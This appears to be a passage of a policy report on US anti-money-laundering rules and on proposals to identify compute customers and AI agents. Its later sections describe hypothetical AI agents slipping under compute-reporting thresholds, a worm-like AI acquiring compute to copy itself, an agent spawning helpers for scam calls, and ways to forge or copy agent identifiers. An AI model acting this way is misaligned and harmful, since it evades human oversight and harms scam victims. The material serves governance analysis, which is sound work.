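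GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused cash reports, perhaps by raising the threshold. IRS figures suggest a reason not to raise it. In nearly half of the investigations the IRS opened in fiscal 2025, the main suspect had a cash report for less than $20,000, and the median amounts were a little over $12,000. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have eliminated nearly all of these reports. The IRS doesn't say how many of the investigations depended on them, so it is unclear whether losing them would have done harm.

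Better data could settle much of this argument. But GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that FinCEN gets little information from law enforcement on how agencies use the reports or whether they affect the outcome of a case. A law passed at the start of 2021 required the government to publish such statistics, and Anthony testified that the government was still not complying five years later. Banks also get little feedback. They told GAO's auditors in 2019 that the reports took a lot of work to write and that they wanted to know which ones had helped. They had made similar complaints in 2005.

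### The effect on crime

Useful reports could still have little effect on crime. Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), an article by the researcher Ronald Pol, estimates that the worldwide system affects criminals' finances by less than 0.1 per cent. The calculation appears in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a blog post that wants the laws scrapped:

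1. Criminals generate an estimated $3 trillion a year.
2. Authorities recover about $3 billion of it, or 0.1 per cent.
3. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, over a hundred times what the authorities recover.

The $3 trillion figure is an estimate, and Pol admits that the data are poor and that the findings "cannot be definitive". But other estimates of the share of criminal money that governments seize are also very low. Judge and Kashyap cite a United Nations figure of 0.2 per cent and a European police estimate of 1.1 per cent. Estimates of the total amount of criminal money would have to be many times too high for governments to be seizing a large share of it.

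A more serious objection is that the share seized does not measure how much crime the rules prevent. Controls that scare criminals away from banks, or out of crime altogether, may leave little money to seize, and a weak system in a country with a lot of crime might still seize large sums. Pol's earlier article *Uncomfortable truths?* treats the share seized as only an "interim proxy" for effectiveness. Comparing costs with recoveries is also a strange test, since few people would judge a police force by whether it confiscates more than it spends.

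The best reply to Pol is a post on the finance blog Moneyness, *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023). It argues that controls work mainly by making crime more expensive, citing a study of six Dutch police cases between 2003 and 2011. The police had arrested people who organised cash shipments to Colombia for drug traffickers, and seized their financial records. On a typical shipment of €300,000, the organisers paid about 3 per cent to exchange small notes for €500 ones, 2 to 3 per cent to the courier, and 0.5 per cent for air tickets. Including other expenses, losses and profits, the study put the total cost at 10 to 15 per cent. A bank transfer might have cost about 0.5 per cent.

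Traffickers probably wouldn't have paid this much if they could easily have used a bank. The 9/11 Commission staff drew a similar conclusion from American launderers who switched to smuggling cash. But the study covers only six operations that police caught, and a comment under the post points out that the study calls its explanation of why traffickers used such an expensive method "highly speculative". Another commenter notes that the fees go to other criminals, so criminals as a whole may lose very little. No one knows how much less cocaine people bought because of the fees.

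Measuring deterrence directly would require knowing how much crime there would have been without the rules. Criminals don't publish accounts, and most countries have adopted similar rules under international pressure, which leaves few places for comparison. Levi also points out that the system's goals have never been clear. International inspectors ask countries for numbers of reports, prosecutions and confiscations, while the preventive effects are "assumed rather than measured". A government can improve its results by charging more thieves and drug dealers with laundering their own proceeds, even if this prevents no crime.

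Hidden money occasionally comes to light. In 2009 the IRS offered lower penalties to taxpayers who admitted to secret offshore accounts. Over the following years more than 100,000 people came forward under this and related programs and paid over $11 billion. Judge and Kashyap take this as a sign of how much the system had missed. They still think the present rules are clearly better than none, because investigations would otherwise be slower and more expensive. This is plausible, but a system of this size should do more than improve on having no rules.

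### What compliance costs

GAO's auditors studied 11 banks in detail for their 2020 report. The banks' direct compliance costs in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. The three smallest banks spent about 2 per cent of their operating expenses on compliance, and the three largest spent less than 1 per cent. So small banks had been right in 1999 that such rules would burden them more. On average, checking customers' identities took 29 per cent of the compliance budget and reporting took 28 per cent. The 11 banks were not a representative sample, so their costs can't be scaled up to the whole country.

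National cost estimates are much less reliable. Anthony uses an estimate of $59 billion a year for US financial institutions. The Bank Policy Institute's 19 members, each with assets of about $50 billion or more, reported spending about $2.4 billion and employing more than 14,000 people. Judging by the number of suspicious activity reports filed nationally in 2014 and 2022, these banks filed between a sixth and two fifths of the 2017 total. If every other institution had spent the same amount per report, the national cost would have been roughly $6 billion to $14 billion. Costs have risen since, and small firms probably spend more per report, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. The $59 billion may include work that firms would do anyway, such as preventing fraud against themselves.

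Pol's $300 billion is a worldwide figure of the same kind. A widely cited survey by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, put the global total at $274 billion in 2022.

The government's estimates may be too low. FinCEN has assumed that a suspicious activity report takes 1.98 hours, whereas a Bank Policy Institute survey found an average of 21.41 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. At the institute's figure, its members' 640,000 reports would have needed nearly 7,000 full-time workers, about half of their compliance staff. At FinCEN's figure, the reports would have needed fewer than 700, which seems too few for a compliance staff of about 14,000. The 21.41-hour average and the staff numbers both come from the institute, which is a lobby group, but they are consistent with each other.

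### Closed accounts

A bank can also save money by dropping customers who are expensive to check, a practice bankers call "de-risking". The New York bank in the earlier example might earn a few thousand dollars a year from its Caribbean client. If monitoring the account costs more than that, or if one bad payment could bring a large fine, the bank has good reason to close the account, even if the client has done nothing wrong.

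GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) has the best figures on money transmitters. Of 86 banks that served these firms and answered a survey, 40 had closed at least one transmitter's account between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering. Common reasons were that the customer had not supplied information the bank needed, or that compliance costs had made the account unprofitable. Closures for the first reason may show the rules working as Congress intended, but closing an account for the second punishes a firm for the kind of business it is in. Migrants may then pay more to send money home, or turn to informal dealers whom investigators find harder to watch.

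There is less evidence on charities and foreign banks. Levi reports that banks have closed the accounts of charities, and that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank regard de-risking as a problem. De-risking particularly affects countries on the international "grey list" of places with weak controls, whose banks find it harder and more expensive to get correspondent accounts. The House Financial Services Committee has held several hearings on its effects on the Caribbean. None of this shows how many accounts banks closed because of the rules and how many they would have closed anyway.

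Anthony adds cases in which foreign governments used the rules against their opponents. In one, Anna Chechovich, who works for Russia's Anti-Corruption Foundation, lost access to banking in the United States after the Russian government labelled the foundation a terrorist organization. American law does not require a bank to accept Russia's label, so the bank was presumably avoiding trouble, since closing one person's account is nearly always cheaper than finding out whether an accusation is true. Anthony is a campaigner who considers some of these people friends, and a few cases can't show how often this happens.

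### Leaks and misuse

Ron Paul worried in 1998 that hackers would get into the government's files. In 2020, reporters obtained more than 2,500 FinCEN documents, most of them suspicious activity reports. According to Judge and Kashyap, the leak raised doubts about whether FinCEN and the agencies that use its data could keep that data confidential, but it also exposed serious weaknesses in the controls of five of the world's largest banks, which the public would not otherwise have learned about.

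The leaked reports were a tiny part of the database, but they show the risk to customers. A report records a bank's suspicion, which may be mistaken, and the bank is not allowed to tell the customer about it. Customers therefore have no chance to correct a report before it leaks. In fiscal 2025, 464 agencies could search the reports through FinCEN's portal. Anthony says that several police officers have used law enforcement databases such as FinCEN's to stalk former partners, though he doesn't say how many used FinCEN's.

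### The argument over warrants

Critics' main constitutional objection is that the government collects millions of reports on people's finances without asking a judge. The Fourth Amendment normally requires a warrant, based on probable cause, before the police search someone's private papers. Anthony would at least raise the reporting thresholds, and would prefer to abolish the reports or repeal the Bank Secrecy Act. Under any of these changes, investigators could still get a warrant for a suspect's records. In a Cato survey, 83 per cent of Americans said the government should need one. The result suggests that many customers expect more privacy than they have, although Cato is not neutral on this issue and people might answer differently if a question mentioned drug cartels.

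The Supreme Court's reasoning gives the objection some support. When the Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act in 1974, Justices Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions". The Court had described the reported transactions as "abnormally large". Anthony notes that $10,000, the reporting threshold, would have bought two new Corvettes in 1970. It buys far less now, and many more businesses have to report.

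The government's legal defense still rests on *United States v. Miller*, the 1976 ruling that customers have no Fourth Amendment claim over their bank's records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a phone company's records of a customer's movements, but said it was leaving *Miller* undisturbed.

The practical argument for collecting the reports without a warrant is that investigators need them before they have enough evidence to get one. Guy Ficco, the head of IRS Criminal Investigation, calls the data "often the first signal that something isn't right". This is a real problem for critics, because a judge can't authorise a search of someone nobody suspects yet. But the IRS's own figures suggest that it affects a minority of cases. In about 88 per cent of its investigations, something other than a report raised the first suspicion, so agents already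 had a suspect. They might still have lacked probable cause for a warrant. A subpoena would have been easier to get because it requires less evidence, but it would have been slower than a database search, and useless if agents didn't know which bank to ask.

Courts have recently been more sympathetic to the critics when FinCEN lowered the reporting threshold. Its 2025 border order set the threshold at $200, which would have taken one small firm from nine reports a week to an estimated 50,000. A Texas court blocked the order, finding that it "likely violates the Fourth Amendment" and comparing it to "using a blunderbuss to target a fly". That ruling and the one in California were preliminary and concerned an extreme order, so neither threatens the ordinary $10,000 reports. When FinCEN raised the threshold, it also enlarged the area, at one point covering 126 ZIP codes with 3.2 million residents.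 A few days later, its director could not tell Congress how many criminals the border reports had caught.

Some members of Congress have also asked GAO to investigate how agencies search financial records. According to Coin Center, a group that campaigns for cryptocurrency users, the members allege that FinCEN and the FBI have run "dragnet searches" that include customers nobody suspects. They also question the Justice Department's use of an old law on court orders to make firms monitor transactions. If the searches took place as alleged, they would raise the question about sweeping inquiries that *Miller* left open.

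### Terrorism, ordinary crime and sanctions

The case for the system depends on what it is supposed to do. The FBI figures that FinCEN published for fiscal 2025 show large differences between types of investigation:

| FBI program | Active investigations linked to suspicious activity or currency transaction reports |
|---|---|
| Organised crime and drugs | 47.6% |
| Complex financial crime | 38.8% |
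| Transnational organised crime involving designated terrorist groups | 32.8% |
| Public corruption | 27.4% |
| International terrorism | 15.1% |

Terrorism, the reason Congress acted in October 2001, comes last. It also accounts for only about 0.013 per cent of suspicious activity reports, by Anthony's count. Section 314(a) lets investigators send a suspect's name to banks across the country. More than a third of these cases concerned terrorism in 2003, but in fiscal 2025 only 58 of 1,065 requests did, and the rest concerned money laundering.

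The reports may still be useful against terrorism despite the small numbers, since there are far fewer terrorists than fraudsters and one good lead could save many lives. In *The key lesson from 9/11 for banks*, a trade-press article, O'Donoghue writes that banks now monitor accounts much better than in 2001, and that the US government has credited financial institutions with helping to stop a suspected plot against transatlantic airliners. But O'Donoghue concedes that terrorists' spending still tends to look ordinary, as the hijackers' did. There is evidence that financial records help agents learn more about suspects they already have, but very little evidence that banks can pick out unknown terrorists. Future statistics may be harder to interpret, because the government now designates some drug cartels as terrorist organizations.

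The evidence is much stronger for ordinary crime. Most federal investigators surveyed said they used the reports, and close to half of the FBI's organised crime and drug cases are linked to one. Section 314(a) requests in fiscal 2025 named 6,883 people and businesses and produced 64,259 matches, about nine for each name. Agents could hardly have found so many accounts by calling banks one at a time. FinCEN also helps victims of online fraud recover money by quickly contacting its counterparts abroad. In fiscal 2025 victims reported $362.6 million in losses to this program, and foreign partners froze half of that amount. Victims had recovered $95.5 million by the end of the year. The system therefore helps to solve crimes and sometimes to return stolen money. We still don't know whether it makes these crimes less common, and the unread cash reports suggest that a smaller system could do much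 of the same work.

Sanctions had little place in the 2001 debate beyond freezing terrorists' assets, but enforcing them has become an important use of the system. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, FinCEN analysed about 7,000 reports and found 454 describing transactions linked to Russian oligarchs, senior officials and people under sanctions. Most of the 454 mentioned FinCEN's earlier guidance, so banks had probably learned from it what to look for. By March 2023 the United States and its allies had frozen more than $58 billion of sanctioned Russians' assets, though the compliance system was only one of several tools they used.

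Screening customers against sanctions lists almost never finds a sanctioned person. Banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey reported a median true match rate of 0.00004 per cent, or about one in 2.5 million checks. The rate may be low partly because screening deters sanctioned people from opening accounts in their own names. They are more likely to use front companies, which a name check won't catch.

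FinCEN used suspicious activity reports to trace about $9 billion in possible Iranian "shadow banking" in 2024, according to Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity*. The term refers to networks that move money for Iran while hiding its involvement. The Treasury can use this analysis to choose its next targets. But the reports described transactions that had already reached US financial institutions, so they are stronger evidence that the system can trace sanctions evasion than that it can stop it.

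## Proposals to identify the customers of computing providers, 2021 to 2026

Compute providers rent out computers that customers control over the internet, often by the hour. US providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before letting them use advanced AI chips, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). As of December 2026, this still seems true for data centres inside the United States.

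Proposals to identify the customers of computing providers have had two aims. One is to know who rents ordinary servers, because hackers use them to launch attacks. The other is to find the few customers who train very large AI models, especially customers in China. A rule about ordinary servers has to cover many small accounts, nearly all of which a rule about large training runs can ignore.

### The 2021 order

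President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021), on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. The order is about hackers and does not mention AI. According to the order, foreign hackers rent American servers, then move to new ones and destroy the evidence before investigators can get records through legal process.

The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules that would make US providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. American customers were not covered. For each foreign customer, the provider would keep:

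- a name, address and national identification number;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a virtual currency wallet address;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer used or managed the account, with the date and time of each visit.

The order set no minimum size. It covered virtual servers that share a machine with other customers' servers, whole machines rented to one customer, and even free trials. Providers would hold the records until an investigator asked for them, and the order did not require them to report anyone.

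Much of the rest of the 2021 order resembles section 311 of Title III. If the Commerce Secretary had "reasonable grounds" to conclude that a foreign person regularly used American servers for hacking, or that a country had a significant number of such people, the Secretary could impose "special measures". Before choosing one, the Secretary had to consider whether it would put US firms at a competitive disadvantage or harm legitimate business. Section 311 has five measures, most of them about records and identification, but the order had only two, both of which let the Secretary forbid accounts or put conditions on them.

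Trump did not need a vote in Congress, because he relied on the same emergency powers law that Bush had used to freeze terrorists' assets in September 2001. Providers had no new duties until Commerce wrote the rules, although Trump's national security adviser, O'Brien (2021), said the order "closes a longstanding, critical, security loophole". The 180-day deadline passed in July 2021, and Commerce published its proposal in January 2024. Parts of Title III took effect on fixed dates even if the Treasury was late, but the order had no such provision.

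### A scheme for the largest customers

By 2023 the debate had moved to AI. US export controls had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips. In May 2023 Microsoft proposed a know-your-customer framework for advanced AI similar to the one for banks (Fortune, 2023). In September its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate subcommittee that the law should require AI developers to know their customers, their cloud and their content (Smith, 2023).

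Egan and Heim published a more detailed scheme a month later. It would apply to both American and foreign customers, but only those whose total use exceeded a set number of computing operations. They suggested setting the initial threshold at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time. That threshold would have covered only a handful of models.

Above that threshold, the provider would collect the company's registration papers, the names of its directors, and the date of birth, nationality, home address and identification number of every beneficial owner. The customer would have to explain in general terms what the computing power was for, and the provider would watch for use that did not fit the explanation.

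The provider would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Egan and Heim's suggested warning signs include:

- a place on a US sanctions or export blacklist;
- strong links to a country of concern;
- funding from an unclear source;
- a request for far more computing power than the leading models of the day had needed.

Together, these duties closely resemble the know-your-customer rule that US bank regulators withdrew in 1999. But that rule would have covered anyone with a bank account, while Egan and Heim's scheme would cover only a few very large customers. Most of the privacy complaints that defeated the bank rule would therefore not apply to their scheme.

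### Commerce's proposed rule of January 2024

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI extended the 2021 order to foreign resellers of American computing services and directed Commerce to require reports on foreign customers who trained large AI models, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). Commerce published one proposed rule for both orders on 29 January 2024. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, announced the rule in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024).

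Every US provider of rented servers would have had to run a "Customer Identification Program", the name US regulators gave the equivalent duty on banks in 2003. The program would have had to verify foreign customers of any size, and the provider would have had to make sure its foreign resellers ran one too. Providers would have had to certify their programs to Commerce every year, and Commerce could have inspected them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

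The duty to report was much narrower. A provider would have to tell Commerce if it learned of a transaction with a foreign person that "could result in the training of a large AI model" with capabilities useful for hacking. Commerce left the technical definition of such a model for later. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model, even those unrelated to hacking.

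The proposal would have let Commerce bar particular foreign customers or exempt providers with good enough security practices. According to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' notes, it allowed both civil and criminal enforcement. Providers would have had a year after the rule became final to set up their programs.

Comments closed on 29 April 2024, but the rule isn't in force. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that Smith was due on 8 December 2026 to urge the government to make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI and report suspicious behaviour. He would have little reason to ask for this if Commerce had finished its rule. It is unclear whether Commerce has formally withdrawn the proposal or left it pending.

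The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's AI order, including its instruction to require reports on AI training. The 2021 order did not depend on Biden's, and earlier that month the White House's *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* still listed it among the orders behind the continuing cyber emergency. Commerce could therefore probably revive the identification program without Congress, but it would need another legal basis for the training reports.

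### Bills on renting chips

Members of Congress have concentrated on China. A House bill of July 2023 would have banned Americans from supporting the remote use of restricted chips by anyone in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban, because they expected Chinese customers to rent elsewhere or build their own systems. They also thought rented chips were easier to control than exported ones, because a provider can see how much computing power a customer is using and cut off access, while nobody can recall a chip that has reached China.

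In 2025 Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill had passed the House by November 2026 but was not yet law, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026). Providers would have to know something about their customers to obey such controls.

In June 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Cloud Security Act, a less demanding bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Gottheimer said adversaries should not be able to get around export controls by "simply renting what they can't buy", as quoted in IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). But the system would depend on companies reporting their own paying customers, and it would not require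 companies to identify them.

The Chip Security Act is sometimes mentioned alongside these bills, but it would check where exported chips are, not who uses them. Congress was negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill in November 2026, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The company ownership register also became law as part of an annual defence bill.

### The November 2026 rule

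Commerce issued a rule on overseas data centres on 16 November 2026, before Congress acted, and the rule took effect three days later. Agencies usually take comments first, but Commerce cited a 2018 export control law that allowed it to skip this step (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. The United States suspects Megaspeed of diverting restricted chips to China. The scandal may have sped up the rule, but officials are unlikely to have written all 132 pages in a few days. Morrison Foerster writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final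 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that observers had generally expected some of the changes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule itself, works through export licences:

1. A company wants to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad.
2. It must check who will use them, including who directly or indirectly owns the data centre's customers.
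3. It needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will give a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere.
4. If the data centre takes on such customers only after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence.

Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Online shops and social media companies may still rent chips for systems that recommend products or posts.

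The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who the data centre's customers are, because Commerce sees a higher risk that chips sent there will be diverted. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment.

Commerce enforces the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for artificial intelligence.)

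Because the rule regulates exports, it does not appear to cover chips that stay in the United States. A data centre in Malaysia may now have to investigate a Chinese customer that a data centre in Virginia could accept without checks under this rule. Smith's proposal would fill that gap.

| Proposal | Who must identify whom | What triggers a report or licence | Who would enforce it | Position in December 2026 |
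|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | US providers; all foreign customers | Nothing; providers keep records | Commerce | No final rule in force |
| Egan and Heim (2023) | Providers with enough chips; very large customers, US or foreign | A match with a high-risk profile | Commerce, with new staff | Research proposal |
| Commerce rule (2024) | US providers and their foreign resellers; all foreign customers | Knowledge that a foreign customer may train a large AI model | Commerce | Never took effect |
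| Lawler bill (2025) | Depends on the export rules Commerce would write | Remote access that needs a licence | Commerce | Passed the House |
| Cloud Security Act (2026) | Nobody | A provider's own suspicion, voluntarily reported | No duty to enforce | Introduced in June |
| Commerce rule (2026) | Chip exporters and overseas data centres; their customers and the customers' owners | Large-scale service to companies from China and other listed places; sending advanced chips to five higher-risk countries, unless to a US company | Commerce | In force since 19 November |

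### What a training threshold would miss

Suppose an AI agent rents one server with eight GPUs, the chips used for most AI work. Each GPU can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and the agent uses 40 per cent of that capacity on average.

- Eight GPUs at 40 per cent perform 8 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.2 × 10^15 operations a second.
- A day has 86,400 seconds, so the server performs about 2.8 × 10^20 operations a day.
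- Biden's 2023 order used 10^26 operations as its provisional threshold for a large model. At this rate, the server would take about 360,000 days to reach it, or nearly 1,000 years.

A developer would need about 32,000 of these GPUs to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. A provider could hardly overlook an order that large, so a training threshold works for finding very large projects. But the government would learn nothing from it about the agent's server, which could not train a leading model but could run many existing ones or launch cyberattacks.

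Commerce's 2026 rule has a much lower threshold, which Morrison Foerster gives as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works with. If the GPUs in the example reach their speed with 16-bit numbers, each scores 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. Those 750 would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a leading model quickly, but the agent's server reaches only about 1 per cent of the threshold.

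Egan and Heim considered this kind of customer in a footnote, where they imagine an AI system that spreads like a computer worm and tries to acquire more computing power, perhaps to copy itself. They suggest ensuring that everyone who gets access to computing power is a legitimate legal entity. But their scheme would not ensure this for a system that rented one server, or even a hundred servers from different companies.

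The 2021 order would cover a single server, but only if the customer was foreign, so it would not cover an agent using an American company's account. The identity check might also show only the name and card on the account, and not that an agent had rented the server. Linking the agent to a responsible person would need a separate scheme.

A rule covering every account, American and foreign, would be more likely to catch the agent. It would also require a student to show identification to rent a server for a class project, and it would record when and from where many innocent people used their accounts. Even a rule covering only foreigners would affect Americans, because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking every customer for some information, and a hacker can always claim to be American.

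### What a provider can check

A provider knows how many hours a customer has rented each chip, because it charges by the hour. It can roughly estimate the total number of operations from those hours, without looking at the customer's code or data. It also knows how the customer wants the chips connected, which helps distinguish training a large model from running one.

The provider can check a company's registration and a person's identity papers, but it usually has to take the customer's word about what the computing power is for. Some providers offer "confidential" computing, which is designed so that even the provider cannot see the customer's data.

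Ownership has become harder to check since 2023. Egan and Heim wanted providers to compare customers' answers with government registers. They wrote three months before the US ownership register opened, and the Treasury has since exempted nearly every American company from it. A Chinese developer that rents chips through a new American company could name a front man as the owner, and the provider would have little to check the name against.

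Resellers create the same problem for computing providers that correspondent accounts create for banks. Suppose Delmar Trading, the imaginary company in the earlier bank example, rents servers from a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, which rents them from a provider in Virginia. The provider knows the reseller but may never have heard of Delmar. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have required the provider to ensure that the reseller identified Delmar, which is more than Section 312 of Title III requires of US banks.

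If the Kuala Lumpur company owns its machines, the 2024 proposal would not directly apply, because it covers only US providers and their resellers. Under the 2026 rule, a Malaysian company now needs a licence to import advanced American chips, whoever its customers are. But the rule's limits on renting those chips apply only if the company serves customers from China or the other embargoed places on a large scale, so it might not have to identify Delmar. If the company uses Chinese chips, none of these proposals would require it to identify anyone.

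A large customer could also divide its work among several providers so that none sees the total. Egan and Heim compare this to splitting a cash deposit to stay under $10,000. Providers could detect this by comparing their customers, but US competition law may restrict such cooperation between rivals. Section 314 of Title III gave banks legal protection for sharing their suspicions, and compute providers would probably need similar protection.

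### Cost and privacy

Industry lawyers complained mainly about the amount of work the 2024 proposal would require. Morrison Foerster described its know-your-customer obligations as "expansive". Egan and Heim argue that their own scheme would cost little, since it would affect a few rich customers of a few large providers. That is convincing for their scheme, but the 2024 proposal would have covered every foreign customer of every US provider, including small hosting companies. If banking is a guide, small providers would spend a larger share of their budgets on compliance than Amazon or Microsoft would. Commerce's power to exempt well-run providers might reduce the burden, though a small company might find it expensive to prove that it qualified.

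Strict checks could also send foreign customers to providers in other countries. A rule for all US providers would stop them from competing for customers by asking fewer questions, which was the Federal Reserve's argument for the 1998 bank rule. Foreign providers could still do so, which is why Egan and Heim want other countries to adopt similar rules. Microsoft's support shows that at least one large provider thinks such a law would be acceptable. Its support is weaker evidence that other providers could comply cheaply, because Microsoft competes with smaller companies that would find compliance harder.

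The privacy objection is strongest against rules that cover small accounts. In 2021 the law firm Wiley warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* that Trump's order could expand the government's ability to "monitor and track users" of internet services. The order's defenders can answer that providers, not the government, would keep the records, and that the order directed Commerce to limit outsiders' access to them. This makes the order less intrusive than the bank system, in which millions of reports go to the Treasury automatically. But later rules could add reporting, as the 2024 proposal did for AI training.

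A serious criminal might also avoid identification by using a stolen identity or another person's account. This would take effort and money, so the checks might deter careless hackers, but there is no good estimate of how many. The checks' effect would also depend heavily on enforcement. Egan and Heim note that many banks ignored their reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

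Identification could be more useful once the government has a suspect's name. But neither the 2021 order nor Egan and Heim's scheme would let investigators send that name to every compute provider at once, as section 314(a) allows with financial firms. An investigator who knew a suspect was renting servers, but not from which company, would still have to ask the companies one by one.

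## Proposals to identify AI agents, 2024 to 2026

Agent identification is meant to show whether an AI agent was using a rented server, which agent it was, and whether its owner had told it to attack anyone. Knowing who rented the server does not establish any of this. Researchers began publishing detailed designs in 2024, and card networks have since written rules for recognising agents that shop, but no US federal law appears to require an agent to carry an identifier.

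### What an identifier would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed a separate ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which roughly means one user's session with it. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently because their users give them different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one. Similarly, aircraft have tail numbers because an inspector needs the history of a particular Boeing 747 as well as facts about all 747s.

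A company that runs agents for its customers could put these things in a basic ID:

- an identifier such as "bootfinder-3:88412", in which the first part names the system and the second the instance;
- a system card, which is a document describing the underlying model and how it performed in tests;
- a link to past incidents involving the system;
- the identifiers of any agent that created this one, and of any agents it has created.

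The ID could also name the company. Chan and his co-authors would add the user's identity only where the stakes are high, and perhaps let only government authorities see it.

The links between agents matter because an agent can divide its work among other agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates helpers at several AI companies to make the calls. The phone company records each helper's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The paper concedes that the police could probably do this with internet addresses too, so the IDs might only save time.

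An agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or fine it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The name need not be public, much as anyone can read a car's number plate but the owner's name is in a registry.

### How another system would check it

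The check relies on digital signatures. The company that runs the agent creates two linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. It uses the private key to compute a signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can test whether the signature and message match. If someone changes a single character of the message, the test fails.

The 2024 paper considers three ways to cheat:

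- An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient. Ordinary web encryption already prevents this.
- An attacker could invent an ID in a reputable company's name. The company's signature would be missing or wrong.
- An attacker could copy a genuine ID onto a different agent. To prevent this, the company has to bind the ID to each message its own agent sends.

A valid signature does not show that an ID's contents are true. By April 2024, for instance, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card.

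*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run many copies of it at once. If an agent's private key is stored with the weights, anyone who copies both can run a second agent that signs as the first. The survey concludes that nobody can guarantee that an instance is unique without tying it to particular hardware.

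### Signing over limited authority

A shop also needs to know whether the agent's owner has allowed it to buy anything. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, designed something like a power of attorney for agents, based on the standards that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. Suppose that Dana, an imaginary customer, wants her agent to buy hiking boots:

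1. Dana logs in with an identity provider, which issues a token, or signed digital record, saying who she is.
2. She registers her agent with the provider. The agent has a token of its own.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It sets out what the agent may do and when its authority ends.
4. The shop checks with the provider that the tokens are genuine, and that the purchase is within Dana's limits.

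South and his co-authors want the most important limits written in a formal language that ordinary software can enforce, because an AI system may misread a phrase like "sensitive data". An AI system could draft the rules from Dana's plain-language instructions, and she would review them. Even if someone tricked the agent, it could not use an account or file that the rules excluded. The main weakness is that Dana may approve requests without reading them, as people tend to do when they get too many.

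Another proposal, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), deals with agents that delegate tasks to other agents. No agent could pass on more authority than it had, and the service receiving the final request would have to check every delegation in the chain. If Dana's agent were allowed to spend $150, it could not authorise another agent to spend $200. A shop using this system would know more about who was behind an order than a New York bank knows about who is behind a foreign bank's payment. But *AI Identity* found no technical standard that covers a delegation from beginning to end.

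### What exists in December 2026

The US government's main work on the subject is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In January 2026, NIST published a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. In February, it launched a wider program to encourage standards written by industry, according to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*.

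That month *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) also proposed a NIST project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. The project would cover agents that businesses use on their own systems, but would not at first address "external agents from untrusted sources", the agents a shop or phone company has most reason to worry about.

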